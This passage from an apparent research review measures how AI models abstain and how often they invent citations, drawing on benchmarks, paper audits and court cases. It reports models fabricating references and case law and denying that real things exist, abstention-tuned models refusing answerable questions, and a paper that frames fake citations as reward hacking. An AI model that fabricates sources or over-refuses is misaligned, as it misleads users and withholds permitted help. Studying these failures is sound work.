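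Abstention also fell within mathematics and science, the subjects the developers had trained these models on. To make unanswerable problems, the researchers deleted the background information and kept only the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing information. They also expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

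Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, helps identify the cause because its developers released copies from successive stages of post-training. Training on example replies and then on preferences between replies increased abstention in most situations, but not when the question came with too little information. The next stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. This fits what Kalai and colleagues argue, that models learn to guess when only correct answers earn credit.

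Most AbstentionBench questions have no definite answer for anyone, so the benchmark tests much more than whether a model can separate facts it knows from facts it doesn't. *DeclineCraft* comes closer to testing that separation, because its unanswerable questions concern features added to the video game Minecraft after the cut-off date of the documents available to the models.

*DeclineCraft* compares 13 models with reasoning switched on and off, so each model's parameters stay the same. Without retrieved documents, switching reasoning on lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points. In more than half of the lost abstentions, the model instead denied that the thing it was asked about existed. With retrieved documents, the average change was less than one point.

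The benchmark counts it as an error when a model denies that an unfamiliar item exists, because the model cannot know what the game has added since its training. For instance, Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give 0 armour points, but the item is real and gives 4. In PhantomBench, denying that something exists is always correct. A legal model could therefore do well there by denying every term it didn't recognise, and then tell a lawyer that a new statute does not exist. Testers need recent real subjects as well as invented ones to catch this.

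### Models tuned to abstain

*DeclineCraft* also includes three models that developers had tuned to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 7B, declined many questions that the model it was built from could answer. The table shows how selective the three models were when given retrieved documents. The table also includes Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model Abstain-R1 was built from, run with Abstain-R1's prompt.

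| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 32.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 51.6 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 60.8 |

Trust-Align 3B scored 22.7% for accuracy on all answerable questions and the larger version scored 24.5%, compared with 49.1% and 57.9% for the models they were built from. On the questions they attempted, both were about as accurate as those models, so most of the loss came from refusing too often rather than from forgetting facts.

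Much of Abstain-R1's improvement came from its prompt. With the benchmark's usual prompt, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained on 35.7% of unanswerable questions. Abstain-R1's prompt alone raised this to 75.7%, and the training added another 12 points. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) similarly found that in medicine, giving models an explicit option to abstain had more effect than altering the questions. If the specialised model is tested with its own prompt and the general model with a different one, an effect of the prompt can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the training.

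Retrieved documents improved abstention without this loss of accuracy. Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting in *DeclineCraft*, supplying five passages raised the mean rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and mean accuracy from 24.3% to 68.5%. Letting the models search up to two more times lowered correct abstention to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first reported having no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then found a page on the Magma Cube and described that instead.

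### Agreement with the controlled experiments

SaulLM and BioMistral fit the controlled finding that fine-tuning can weaken abstention, and Trust-Align shows the same kind of over-refusal that An and Xu measured. MedGemma and the early stages of Tülu 3 don't fit a simple rule that fine-tuning makes models abstain less. They may not contradict the experiments, though, because Shen and Pletenev trained their models on data without refusals, whereas developers usually include some when they train an assistant.

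Even a few such examples can change how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated which examples in a fine-tuning set most influenced abstention and rewrote the replies in 2.5% of the set. They then retrained four models of one to seven billion parameters from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. Models abstained more when the new replies admitted ignorance and less when they gave direct answers. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect. Two medical models trained on nearly the same text could therefore abstain at very different rates.

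Field evidence about lost facts is much scarcer. Most of these comparisons report only total accuracy, so a two-point drop like UltraMedical's may hide larger losses. A tester could check by using SLiCK to sort medical questions by how reliably the general model answers them correctly, then asking the specialised model the HighlyKnown ones. This would also show whether a model like MedGemma declines to answer questions that the general model answered correctly.

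## Invented citations counted by prompting models

Invented citations are easier to check than invented medical or legal explanations, which usually take an expert to judge. The cited paper, court case or web page either exists or it doesn't, and a tester can usually find out from public databases. Models can also write thousands of citations when asked, so testers can count errors on a large scale. Prompting a model directly shows how often it invents citations, while counts from published papers and court filings include only the inventions that the people using the models missed.

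### What can be wrong with a citation

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. Other faulty citations refer to a real work but get the authors, year or page numbers wrong. A dead link may point to a page that has gone offline rather than one that never existed. A citation can also be accurate in every detail but refer to a work that doesn't support the claim.

Most large audits don't count citations that fail to support the claim, because someone has to read the source to find the error. Such errors are common, though. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

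Researchers also disagree about which errors make a citation fabricated. If a model combines one real paper's title with another's authors, Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, counts the reference as fabricated because no such work exists, but treats a wrong year or journal as a mistake about a real work. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, judge by the title, so they would count the same reference as a real paper with the wrong authors. Rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

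### Checking one reference step by step

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a paper that does not exist. To check such a reference, a tester first splits it into fields. The table compares the invented paper's fields with those of a real paper with a similar title.

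| Field | GPT-4.1's reference | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra, Sikora | Fader, Hardie, Lee |
| Year | 2010 | 2005 |
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | Journal of Marketing Research |

The tester then searches several databases, since none covers everything. Topaz and colleagues used PubMed, which covers biomedicine, and three broader indexes (Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar). The academic indexes do not cover US court decisions, so Naboulsi looked those up in CourtListener, a legal database. Naboulsi recorded any case not found there as unverifiable, because the database might lack some real cases.

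Next, software compares the reference's title with each title it finds. Topaz and colleagues used the ratio

2M / T

where M is the number of characters that match in order and T is the total number of characters in both titles. Without punctuation, each title in the table has 60 characters, and 31 of them match, so the ratio is 62/120, or about 0.52. That is far below the researchers' threshold of 0.90. If no other title in the databases comes closer, the reference counts as fabricated.

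However, the titles of two different papers can also have a high ratio. For example, "Risk factors for stroke in men" and "Risk factors for stroke in women" score 0.97. Topaz and colleagues therefore inspected every title above the threshold by hand. This removes false matches, but it misses real papers whose titles the model reworded so heavily that they scored below 0.90. A careful tester would also search by hand for a sample of the references that the software rejected.

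### How the threshold changes the rate

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scores the whole reference on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. The RFM titles share six of 14 words and nothing else matches, so the reference scores 26. Naser calls a score of 80 or more a confirmed match and 65 to 79 a probable one, but counts everything below 80 as hallucinated in the main results.

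In another of Niimi's examples, whether a reference to a real work falls below that cutoff may depend on which version the database holds. GPT-4.1 gave the exact title of "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention" and dated it 2022, but invented most of the co-authors. The title earns 60 points. Two of the five surnames are right, which adds eight points if overlap means the share of listed surnames that match. If the database holds the 2022 preprint, the year adds 20, for a total of 88. If it holds the 2023 conference version, the total is 68 and the reference counts as hallucinated.

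Naser collected 69,557 citations from ten models. The next table shows the share of them that would count as invented at different thresholds, calculated from the published score bands.

| Lowest score that counts as real | Citations counted as invented |
|---|---|
| 80 | 41.7% |
| 65 | 17.4% |
| 50 | 4.5% |
| 30 | 2.5% |

The two lowest thresholds are too lenient, since they would accept badly corrupted titles. But a threshold of 80 seems too strict for testing whether a work exists. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 of them real. It also found eight real works among 75 references that scored below 65. If those proportions hold for the whole set, about 17% of the citations were fabricated, and most of the "hallucinated" ones were real works with garbled details.

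The threshold also affects comparisons between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a rate of 56.8% at the higher threshold and 22.8% at the lower one, while GPT-5 nano falls from second best to fifth.

A check can also miss fabricated references. Naboulsi first trusted every citation that the automatic search had confirmed, then had a language model with web access re-examine the doubtful ones. In one part of the study, this raised the estimated share of replies with a fabricated citation from 57.2% to 73.7% for the same replies.

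### How the denominator changes the rate

Topaz and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models. It declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time, and when it did give one, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated a reference in 13.0% of all its responses and declined fewer than 3% of prompts, so its rate among answers is at most 13.4%. Opus 4.8 therefore fabricated less often than Sonnet 4.5 across all responses, but more often when it gave a reference.

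A user who asks for 100 references can estimate how many fakes to expect from the share of fakes among all responses. Once the user has a reference, the chance that it is fake is the share of fakes among answers.

Some studies report the percentage of citations that are fabricated, and others report the percentage of replies. Naboulsi counts a whole reply as fabricated if any citation in it is. The same model can therefore have a much higher rate when replies are counted. If every reply contained five citations and each independently had a 20% chance of being fabricated, about 67% of replies would contain at least one fabricated citation.

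### From the first counts to the 2026 audits

The most often quoted figures come from *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, which William Walters and Esther Wilder published in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors, so about 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

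Topaz and colleagues tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026, all without web search. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%.

That is higher than GPT-4's 18% in 2023, but the two rates come from different tasks, so the increase doesn't show that models have become worse. A model writing a review can cite famous papers, whereas a model filling a gap in a specialised passage often has to cite an obscure one.

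When the models in this study named a real paper and a working identifier for it, they usually gave the right journal (97.1%) and year (95.8%). They listed the authors correctly only 51.7% of the time, and the incorrect lists typically had the right first author followed by invented names. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. But Opus 4.6 got every checked detail right in 54.6% of all its responses, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 19.9%. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the papers supported the passages, so a real but irrelevant paper could count as a success.

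Models released later in 2026 may do much better than the 35.3% from Topaz and colleagues. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis reported by the journal *Nature*. The analysis repeated prompts from earlier studies on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, and the new models almost never attributed information to nonexistent academic sources. But prompts that exposed a fault in 2023 may be easier than filling a gap in a specialised paper, so running the 69-passage test on the newest models would give a clearer answer. Even if the newest models do better, organisations that tune their own often start from smaller or older ones. In Topaz's study, when a developer had models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references.

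### References from models that can search

Showing a model the papers it may cite removes most fabrication. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a supplied set of papers, and at most 1.2% of their first-round citations were to papers outside the set. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.36%.

Searching the open web is less reliable, even when the user names the paper. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 papers. They asked for entries in BibTeX, a standard reference format. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Entries had about eight fields each, so if errors were independent, only about 23% of entries would have been entirely correct. The errors therefore cluster,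 partly because a model sometimes retrieves the wrong paper and gets most fields wrong.

Most errors were omissions. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented, and 1.0% came from another paper or version. The study did not test how often models cite nonexistent works, because the prompts always named a real one.

The researchers then had the models revise their entries against records from clibib, a tool that looks up an identifier in bibliographic databases. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%.

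### Telling invented links from dead ones

Rao and colleagues checked the web addresses that ten search-enabled models and research agents had cited in answers to 100 research questions. Their software requests each address and labels the link non-resolving if the server returns an error or the connection fails. It then looks for that address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is classed as dead; otherwise, the link counts as hallucinated.

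By this rule, 3.0% to 13.3% of links had no trace of ever existing, depending on the model, and 5.4% to 18.5% did not resolve. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, had a pooled hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The agents' pooled rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the rates of most models with ordinary search.

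The rule can make errors in both directions. If a real page goes offline before the archive copies it, the rule labels its address hallucinated. If a website returns a general page for any address, an invented link to that site appears to work and can escape detection. The archive may also have saved such a page, which would make the invented link look dead rather than invented.

Some sites block automated visitors, and Rao and colleagues did not count these responses as failures. When they opened a sample in a real browser, 99.7% of the pages were "not dead", but 83.8% of the sample still showed a barrier such as a paywall. A barrier shows that the website works but doesn't prove that the article exists, so an invented address on a publisher's site could pass as real.

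The rate also depends on which links are counted. In a second set of questions, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, and the researchers counted all of them as working. GPT-5.1's non-resolving rate was 8.5% with these links and 10.4% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate also varied by field, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which checks a link and reports whether it is live, dead or probably invented. The models could replace bad links before finishing their answers. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

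Those final rates count only links the tool could confirm as broken. It could not classify 10% to 20% of the links the models proposed, and in an earlier sample of such links about 11% were dead. If the same share of unclassified links in the final answers is dead, another 1% to 2% of all links are broken. The smaller GPT-5 nano gained less from the tool because it kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. A domain-tuned model may do the same if tuning has made it worse at using tools.

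### Famous works as known facts

A model may or may not have learned a given reference, and models seem to learn references to famous papers best. Niimi had GPT-4.1 suggest 100 computer science papers without searching. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 were real papers with wrong details, and 17 were fabricated. Among the real papers, the similarity between the model's reference and the true record rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75).

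Niimi places the start of reliable recall at about 90 citations and near-verbatim recall at about 1,200. The second figure is only a rough guide. The study's fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

which gives 0.75 at 1,200 citations. The Mega reference, with its invented co-authors, scored 0.80. The correlation also leaves out the fabricated references, which have no true record to compare with, so it measures how well the model recalls details and not how often it invents works.

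Rao and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less studied disorders. In Rao and Callison-Burch's BibTeX test, the models got 92.7% of fields right for popular papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for recent ones, even though they could search. The models probably still relied on memory for the popular papers. GPT-5 answered 49 requests without searching, 48 of them for popular papers, and got 85.1% of the fields right.

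Citation counts only indicate what a model is likely to know. Asking the model repeatedly, as in SLiCK, tests this more directly and also works for references. Naser gave each model each prompt three times. Of the references that appeared only once, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. A tester can therefore sort references by how consistently the base model produces them, leave some of the consistent ones out of the tuning data, and check whether the tuned model still produces them.

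The model's activations also contain information about which citations are real. Naboulsi trained a probe on citations generated by Tülu 3 8B, and it separated fabricated citations from real ones in answers to other questions with an AUROC of 0.886. A probe trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434, no better than chance, so using this signal requires a probe trained on citations.

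### Testing a tuned model before and after

No published study appears to have counted a model's fabricated citations before and after domain tuning. The closest evidence comes from Naboulsi, who tested general post-training. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US federal cases, scientific papers and medical research to 12 versions of three open models, ranging from the pre-trained model to the finished assistant. A third of the questions had a well-known source, a third had an obscure one and a third had none. The table gives the estimated share of replies with a fabricated citation.

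| Models | Question alone | Question with a request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The pre-trained models' low rates are partly an artefact, because a model that cites nothing can't fabricate a citation. The pre-trained OLMo 2 13B cited a source in 5.3% of its replies, compared with 76.3% for the finished assistant. When Naboulsi added a fourth model family, its pre-trained version fabricated more when asked for citations, as the assistants did. Still, most of the rise appeared after the first stage of post-training, which fine-tunes the model on example replies. Domain tuning often uses the same kind of training, so developers have good reason to test for this effect.

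*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* compared a model before and after domain tuning, but it counted invented numbers rather than citations. The rate was 5.4% for the base model and between 64.6% and 90.8% for the finance-tuned versions. Part of this gap may come from formatting, because the detection rule flags expressions such as "$5 million". It flagged 35.0% of the base model's outputs on real company filings, even though the figures came from the filings.

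A citation test run before and after fine-tuning can use Naboulsi's three kinds of question. For the questions with no correct source, the tester must confirm that none exists. Naboulsi searched four databases for each invented subject and rejected it if any title was similar. The base and tuned models need identical prompts, some asking for references and some not. It also matters whether the prompt says the model may admit uncertainty, because in Naboulsi's study such a line reduced the share of replies with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%.

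None of the ten models Naser tested cited anything in 3,030 replies to prompts that did not request references and told the models not to cite papers. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction not to cite. Prompts without a request therefore need to be worded so that they don't also forbid citations.

Suppose a tester asks for one reference on each of 200 subjects, with search switched off, and gets these made-up results.

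| Result | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Real work, all details right | 60 | 75 |
| Real work, some details wrong | 30 | 45 |
| Fabricated work | 30 | 60 |
| Declined to give a reference | 80 | 20 |
| Fabricated, share of all prompts | 15% | 30% |
| Fabricated, share of references given | 25% | 33% |

The number of fabricated references has doubled, from 30 to 60. The tuned model gives 180 references instead of 120, which would produce 45 fakes at the base model's rate of 25%. The other 15 come from its higher fabrication rate. This split is approximate, because the base model probably declined the harder prompts. Comparing the models only on prompts that both answered would show whether the tuned model has become less accurate on subjects the base model attempted. The prompts that only the tuned model answered show how many refusals turned into fabrications.

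The tester should then repeat the whole test with search switched on, using the same search tool for both models and recording every search and its results. A model may not search even when it can. In the BibTeX test, GPT-5 did not search for 12.2% of the popular papers. If the tuned model does worse only with search off, it has probably lost facts or refusals that search can make up for. If it also does worse with search on, the tester can check the records to see whether it searched less often or cited works that its searches never returned.

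A company that tunes a model on its own documents can keep a complete list of the documents the model may cite, including old versions and withdrawn files. Any document number missing from that list is fabricated. Testers in medicine and law can't be as sure, because their databases may omit real sources.

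## Invented citations counted in published papers and court filings

A reference that an auditor cannot find may be invented, have a garbled title or point to an obscure report. In a published paper, the auditor also doesn't know which references came from a model. An auditor can get around both problems by comparing recent papers with papers from before chatbots, when untraceable references must have had other causes.

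### Estimating a total without labelling any reference

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, made this comparison using 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law) host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the researchers took a 10% random sample of recent ones.

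Their software searched for each reference's title in an index built from two large academic catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. Most of the failures they checked by hand were non-academic sources or titles that the software had extracted badly. They therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove entries that didn't look like academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers cited the same title.

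Some references still had no match, but they were not necessarily fabricated. In all four collections, the share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose. The researchers treat the earlier rate as the normal rate of failed matches and attribute the increase above it to language models.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 600 of every 100,000 references were unmatched before 2023 and 990 are unmatched in a later month. If ordinary failures still account for 600, the other 390 are fabricated, a rate of 0.39%. This total can be accurate because the subtraction removes ordinary failures, but it doesn't identify which references are fabricated. Each of the 990 has a 39% chance of being fabricated, so an auditor who accused all of them would be wrong about 600.

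The estimates for August 2025 were:

| Collection | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they appear to have multiplied the count from their sample by about ten. If the true rate there were 0.22% instead of 0.27%, the August total would fall by about 1,500.

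The method also assumes that the ordinary failure rate would have stayed the same without language models, but it might have changed. Papers from 2025 cite other work from 2025, which the catalogues have had little time to index, while they have had years to index the work cited in a 2020 paper. The mix of authors has changed too. On arXiv, the authors linked to fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and their output has since grown almost twice as much. If inexperienced authors make more ordinary mistakes, those mistakes may account for some of the excess.

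I would not expect either effect to explain most of the rise, though.

Across arXiv's subfields, the excess was larger where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (r = 0.441), and individual papers showed the same pattern. Other features of the method make the estimate too low. Like Topaz's audit, it accepts a real title with invented authors. A fabricated title that several papers have copied can also pass the Google Scholar step, and the researchers found a growing number of these titles in Google Scholar.

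Papers with fabricated references usually contain only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. An editor who skims a reference list for obvious fakes will therefore miss most of them.

Screening also misses most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were fabricated. The moderators don't check reference lists systematically, and an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got past them. The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. That figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it shows how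 rarely anyone corrected a fabricated reference before publication, not how many peer review kept out.

### Why most flags are wrong when fakes are rare

An editor deciding whether one reference is fake needs a checker that flags individual references, because an estimated total doesn't show which ones are fake. But fakes are rare, so the checker's flags are hard to trust.

Suppose 10,000 references include 30 fakes, close to the rate in PubMed Central. A checker catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real references. On average it flags 28.5 fakes and 99.7 of the 9,970 real references, so only 28.5 / 128.2, or about 22%, of its flags are right. In general,

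share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of references that are fake, s is the share of fakes the checker catches and f is the share of real references it wrongly flags. The same checker does very differently on different material:

| Source of the references | Fabricated | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 17% |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 27% |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 65% |
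| Replies in Topaz's prompted audit | 55.4% | 99% |

A developer who tests a checker on references straight from a model could therefore think it nearly perfect, but if an editor then used it on submitted papers, most of the references it flagged would be real. Catching every fake would raise the share of correct flags only from 22% to 23%. For 90% of its flags to be correct, the checker would have to wrongly flag only about three real references in 10,000.

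### Conference papers checked by hand

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, dealt with false alarms by checking the flags themselves. They audited all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, including workshops. From about 742,000 references they selected those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, and compared the titles with four databases using

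similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other. If no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, the software flagged the reference.

It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers searched for the flagged works by hand, stopping at the first fabricated one in each paper. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could find no such work, or if a similar work existed but the reference got at least two details wrong, such as the title and authors. They confirmed a fabrication in 295 of the flagged papers, or one in ten.

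| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 (86%) |

Several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence of invented citations than a single flag, because scanning errors and odd formatting rarely cause several false flags in the same reference list. But a conference that investigated only papers with three or more flags would have missed 199 of the 295 papers.

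The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 (20 papers) to 2.59% in 2025 (275 papers), and reached 3.70% at EMNLP 2025. These figures are not comparable with the arXiv rate of 0.39%, which is a share of references. The 275 papers contain at least one fabricated reference each, which makes at least 0.06% of the roughly 446,000 references that the software extracted for that year. The true rate must be higher, because the researchers checked only some of the references and stopped at one fake per paper.

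Computing education shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 flagged references and confirmed by hand that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were fabricated. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 fabricated references has a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, so the title check that Zhao's team used would have accepted it.

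Even a confirmed fabrication doesn't prove that a language model was used to write the paper citing it. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", which more than one paper cites. An author could have copied the entry in good faith, although anyone who tried to read the paper would have found that it didn't exist.

### Court cases

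The most widely used count of invented citations in court filings is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. In an early entry, *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

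The judge also attached one of the invented opinions to the ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal research services, both loaded the opinion's text, with links to other invented cases. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer checking the citation might have found what looked like a real case.

The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A fabricated citation enters the database only if someone notices it, the judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose 1,000 filings contain fabricated citations, someone notices 40% of them, judges write about half of those, and Charlotin finds 80% of the decisions. The database gains 160 cases. If judges start checking more carefully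 and the share noticed rises to 60%, it gains 240, although the number of filings with fabricated citations is the same.

The database grew from 149 cases to 690 in about six months of 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that better detection is unlikely to explain this, because a better search should also have found many cases from 2023 and 2024. The argument is reasonable for searches of court decisions, but those searches can't find fabricated citations that nobody noticed at the time.

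Access to records matters as well. UNC Law Library compared three counts of US cases in early June 2026:

| Courts | Charlotin | Lexis | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | about 720 | 673 | 645 |
| State | about 340 | 216 | 152 |
| All | 1,058 | 889 | 797 |

The Lexis and Westlaw state figures include US territories. The three sources have similar counts for federal courts, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. Access to court information probably differs more between countries. Vaquill, a legal software vendor, found that 1,492 of the database's 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026 came from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that US coverage is strong because court information is easier to get there, so the high US share isn't evidence that American litigants are more careless.

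Trackers also differ in which cases they include. Lee (2026) counts suspected and disputed incidents along with confirmed ones in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, and warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI. Adding those 100 entries to Charlotin's total would mix two measures and count some cases twice.

Charlotin's quarterly case counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which may be right, but the latest counts are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. If cases are assigned to quarters by decision date, at most 117 of the 150 can belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were late additions to earlier quarters. Late additions could easily erase the drop of 27 cases between the first and second quarters.

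Errors may also be getting harder to notice. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. A quick lookup can reveal that a case doesn't exist, but not that a filing misrepresents a real one. If models invent fewer cases but misrepresent more real ones, the number of recorded incidents could therefore fall faster than the number of misleading filings.

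To turn the count into a rate, we would need to know how many filings people wrote with AI. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. However, one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate using filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI text, but those are filings in which somebody got caught, and carefully edited AI text may look different.

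### Why these counts cannot judge a fine-tuned model

The rates in papers are far below the 20% or more that is common in prompted audits, because people found many of a paper's references without a model and removed some of the fabricated ones before publication. The rate in the paper is roughly the product of three shares, and very different combinations give the same result:

| References suggested by a model | Of those, fabricated | Fabrications left in | Fabricated share of all references |
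|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 2% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% |

The model in the second row fabricates citations a tenth as often as the one in the first, but its users check nothing, so fabricated citations are equally common in the published papers. For the same reason, the published rate can rise while models improve. Maxim Topaz, who led the biomedical audit described earlier, told UA.News that fabricated references in papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

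Papers also seldom name the model that suggested a reference. Charlotin's database has a column for the AI tool, but some entries list only "Implied" or "Unidentified", and a name such as ChatGPT does not identify the version or any fine-tuning.

Even when an organisation knows which model its staff use, the number of fabricated citations in its published work depends partly on what staff filter out. Suppose a law firm replaces a general model with one tuned on its own files, and the number of fabricated citations found in its filings falls from six a year to two. The tuned model may be more reliable, or the lawyers may have started checking more carefully after an embarrassing hearing or stopped asking the model for citations. To tell which explanation is right, the firm would need to run the before-and-after citation test described earlier and score the model's unedited replies.

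## How much evidence a high-stakes use needs

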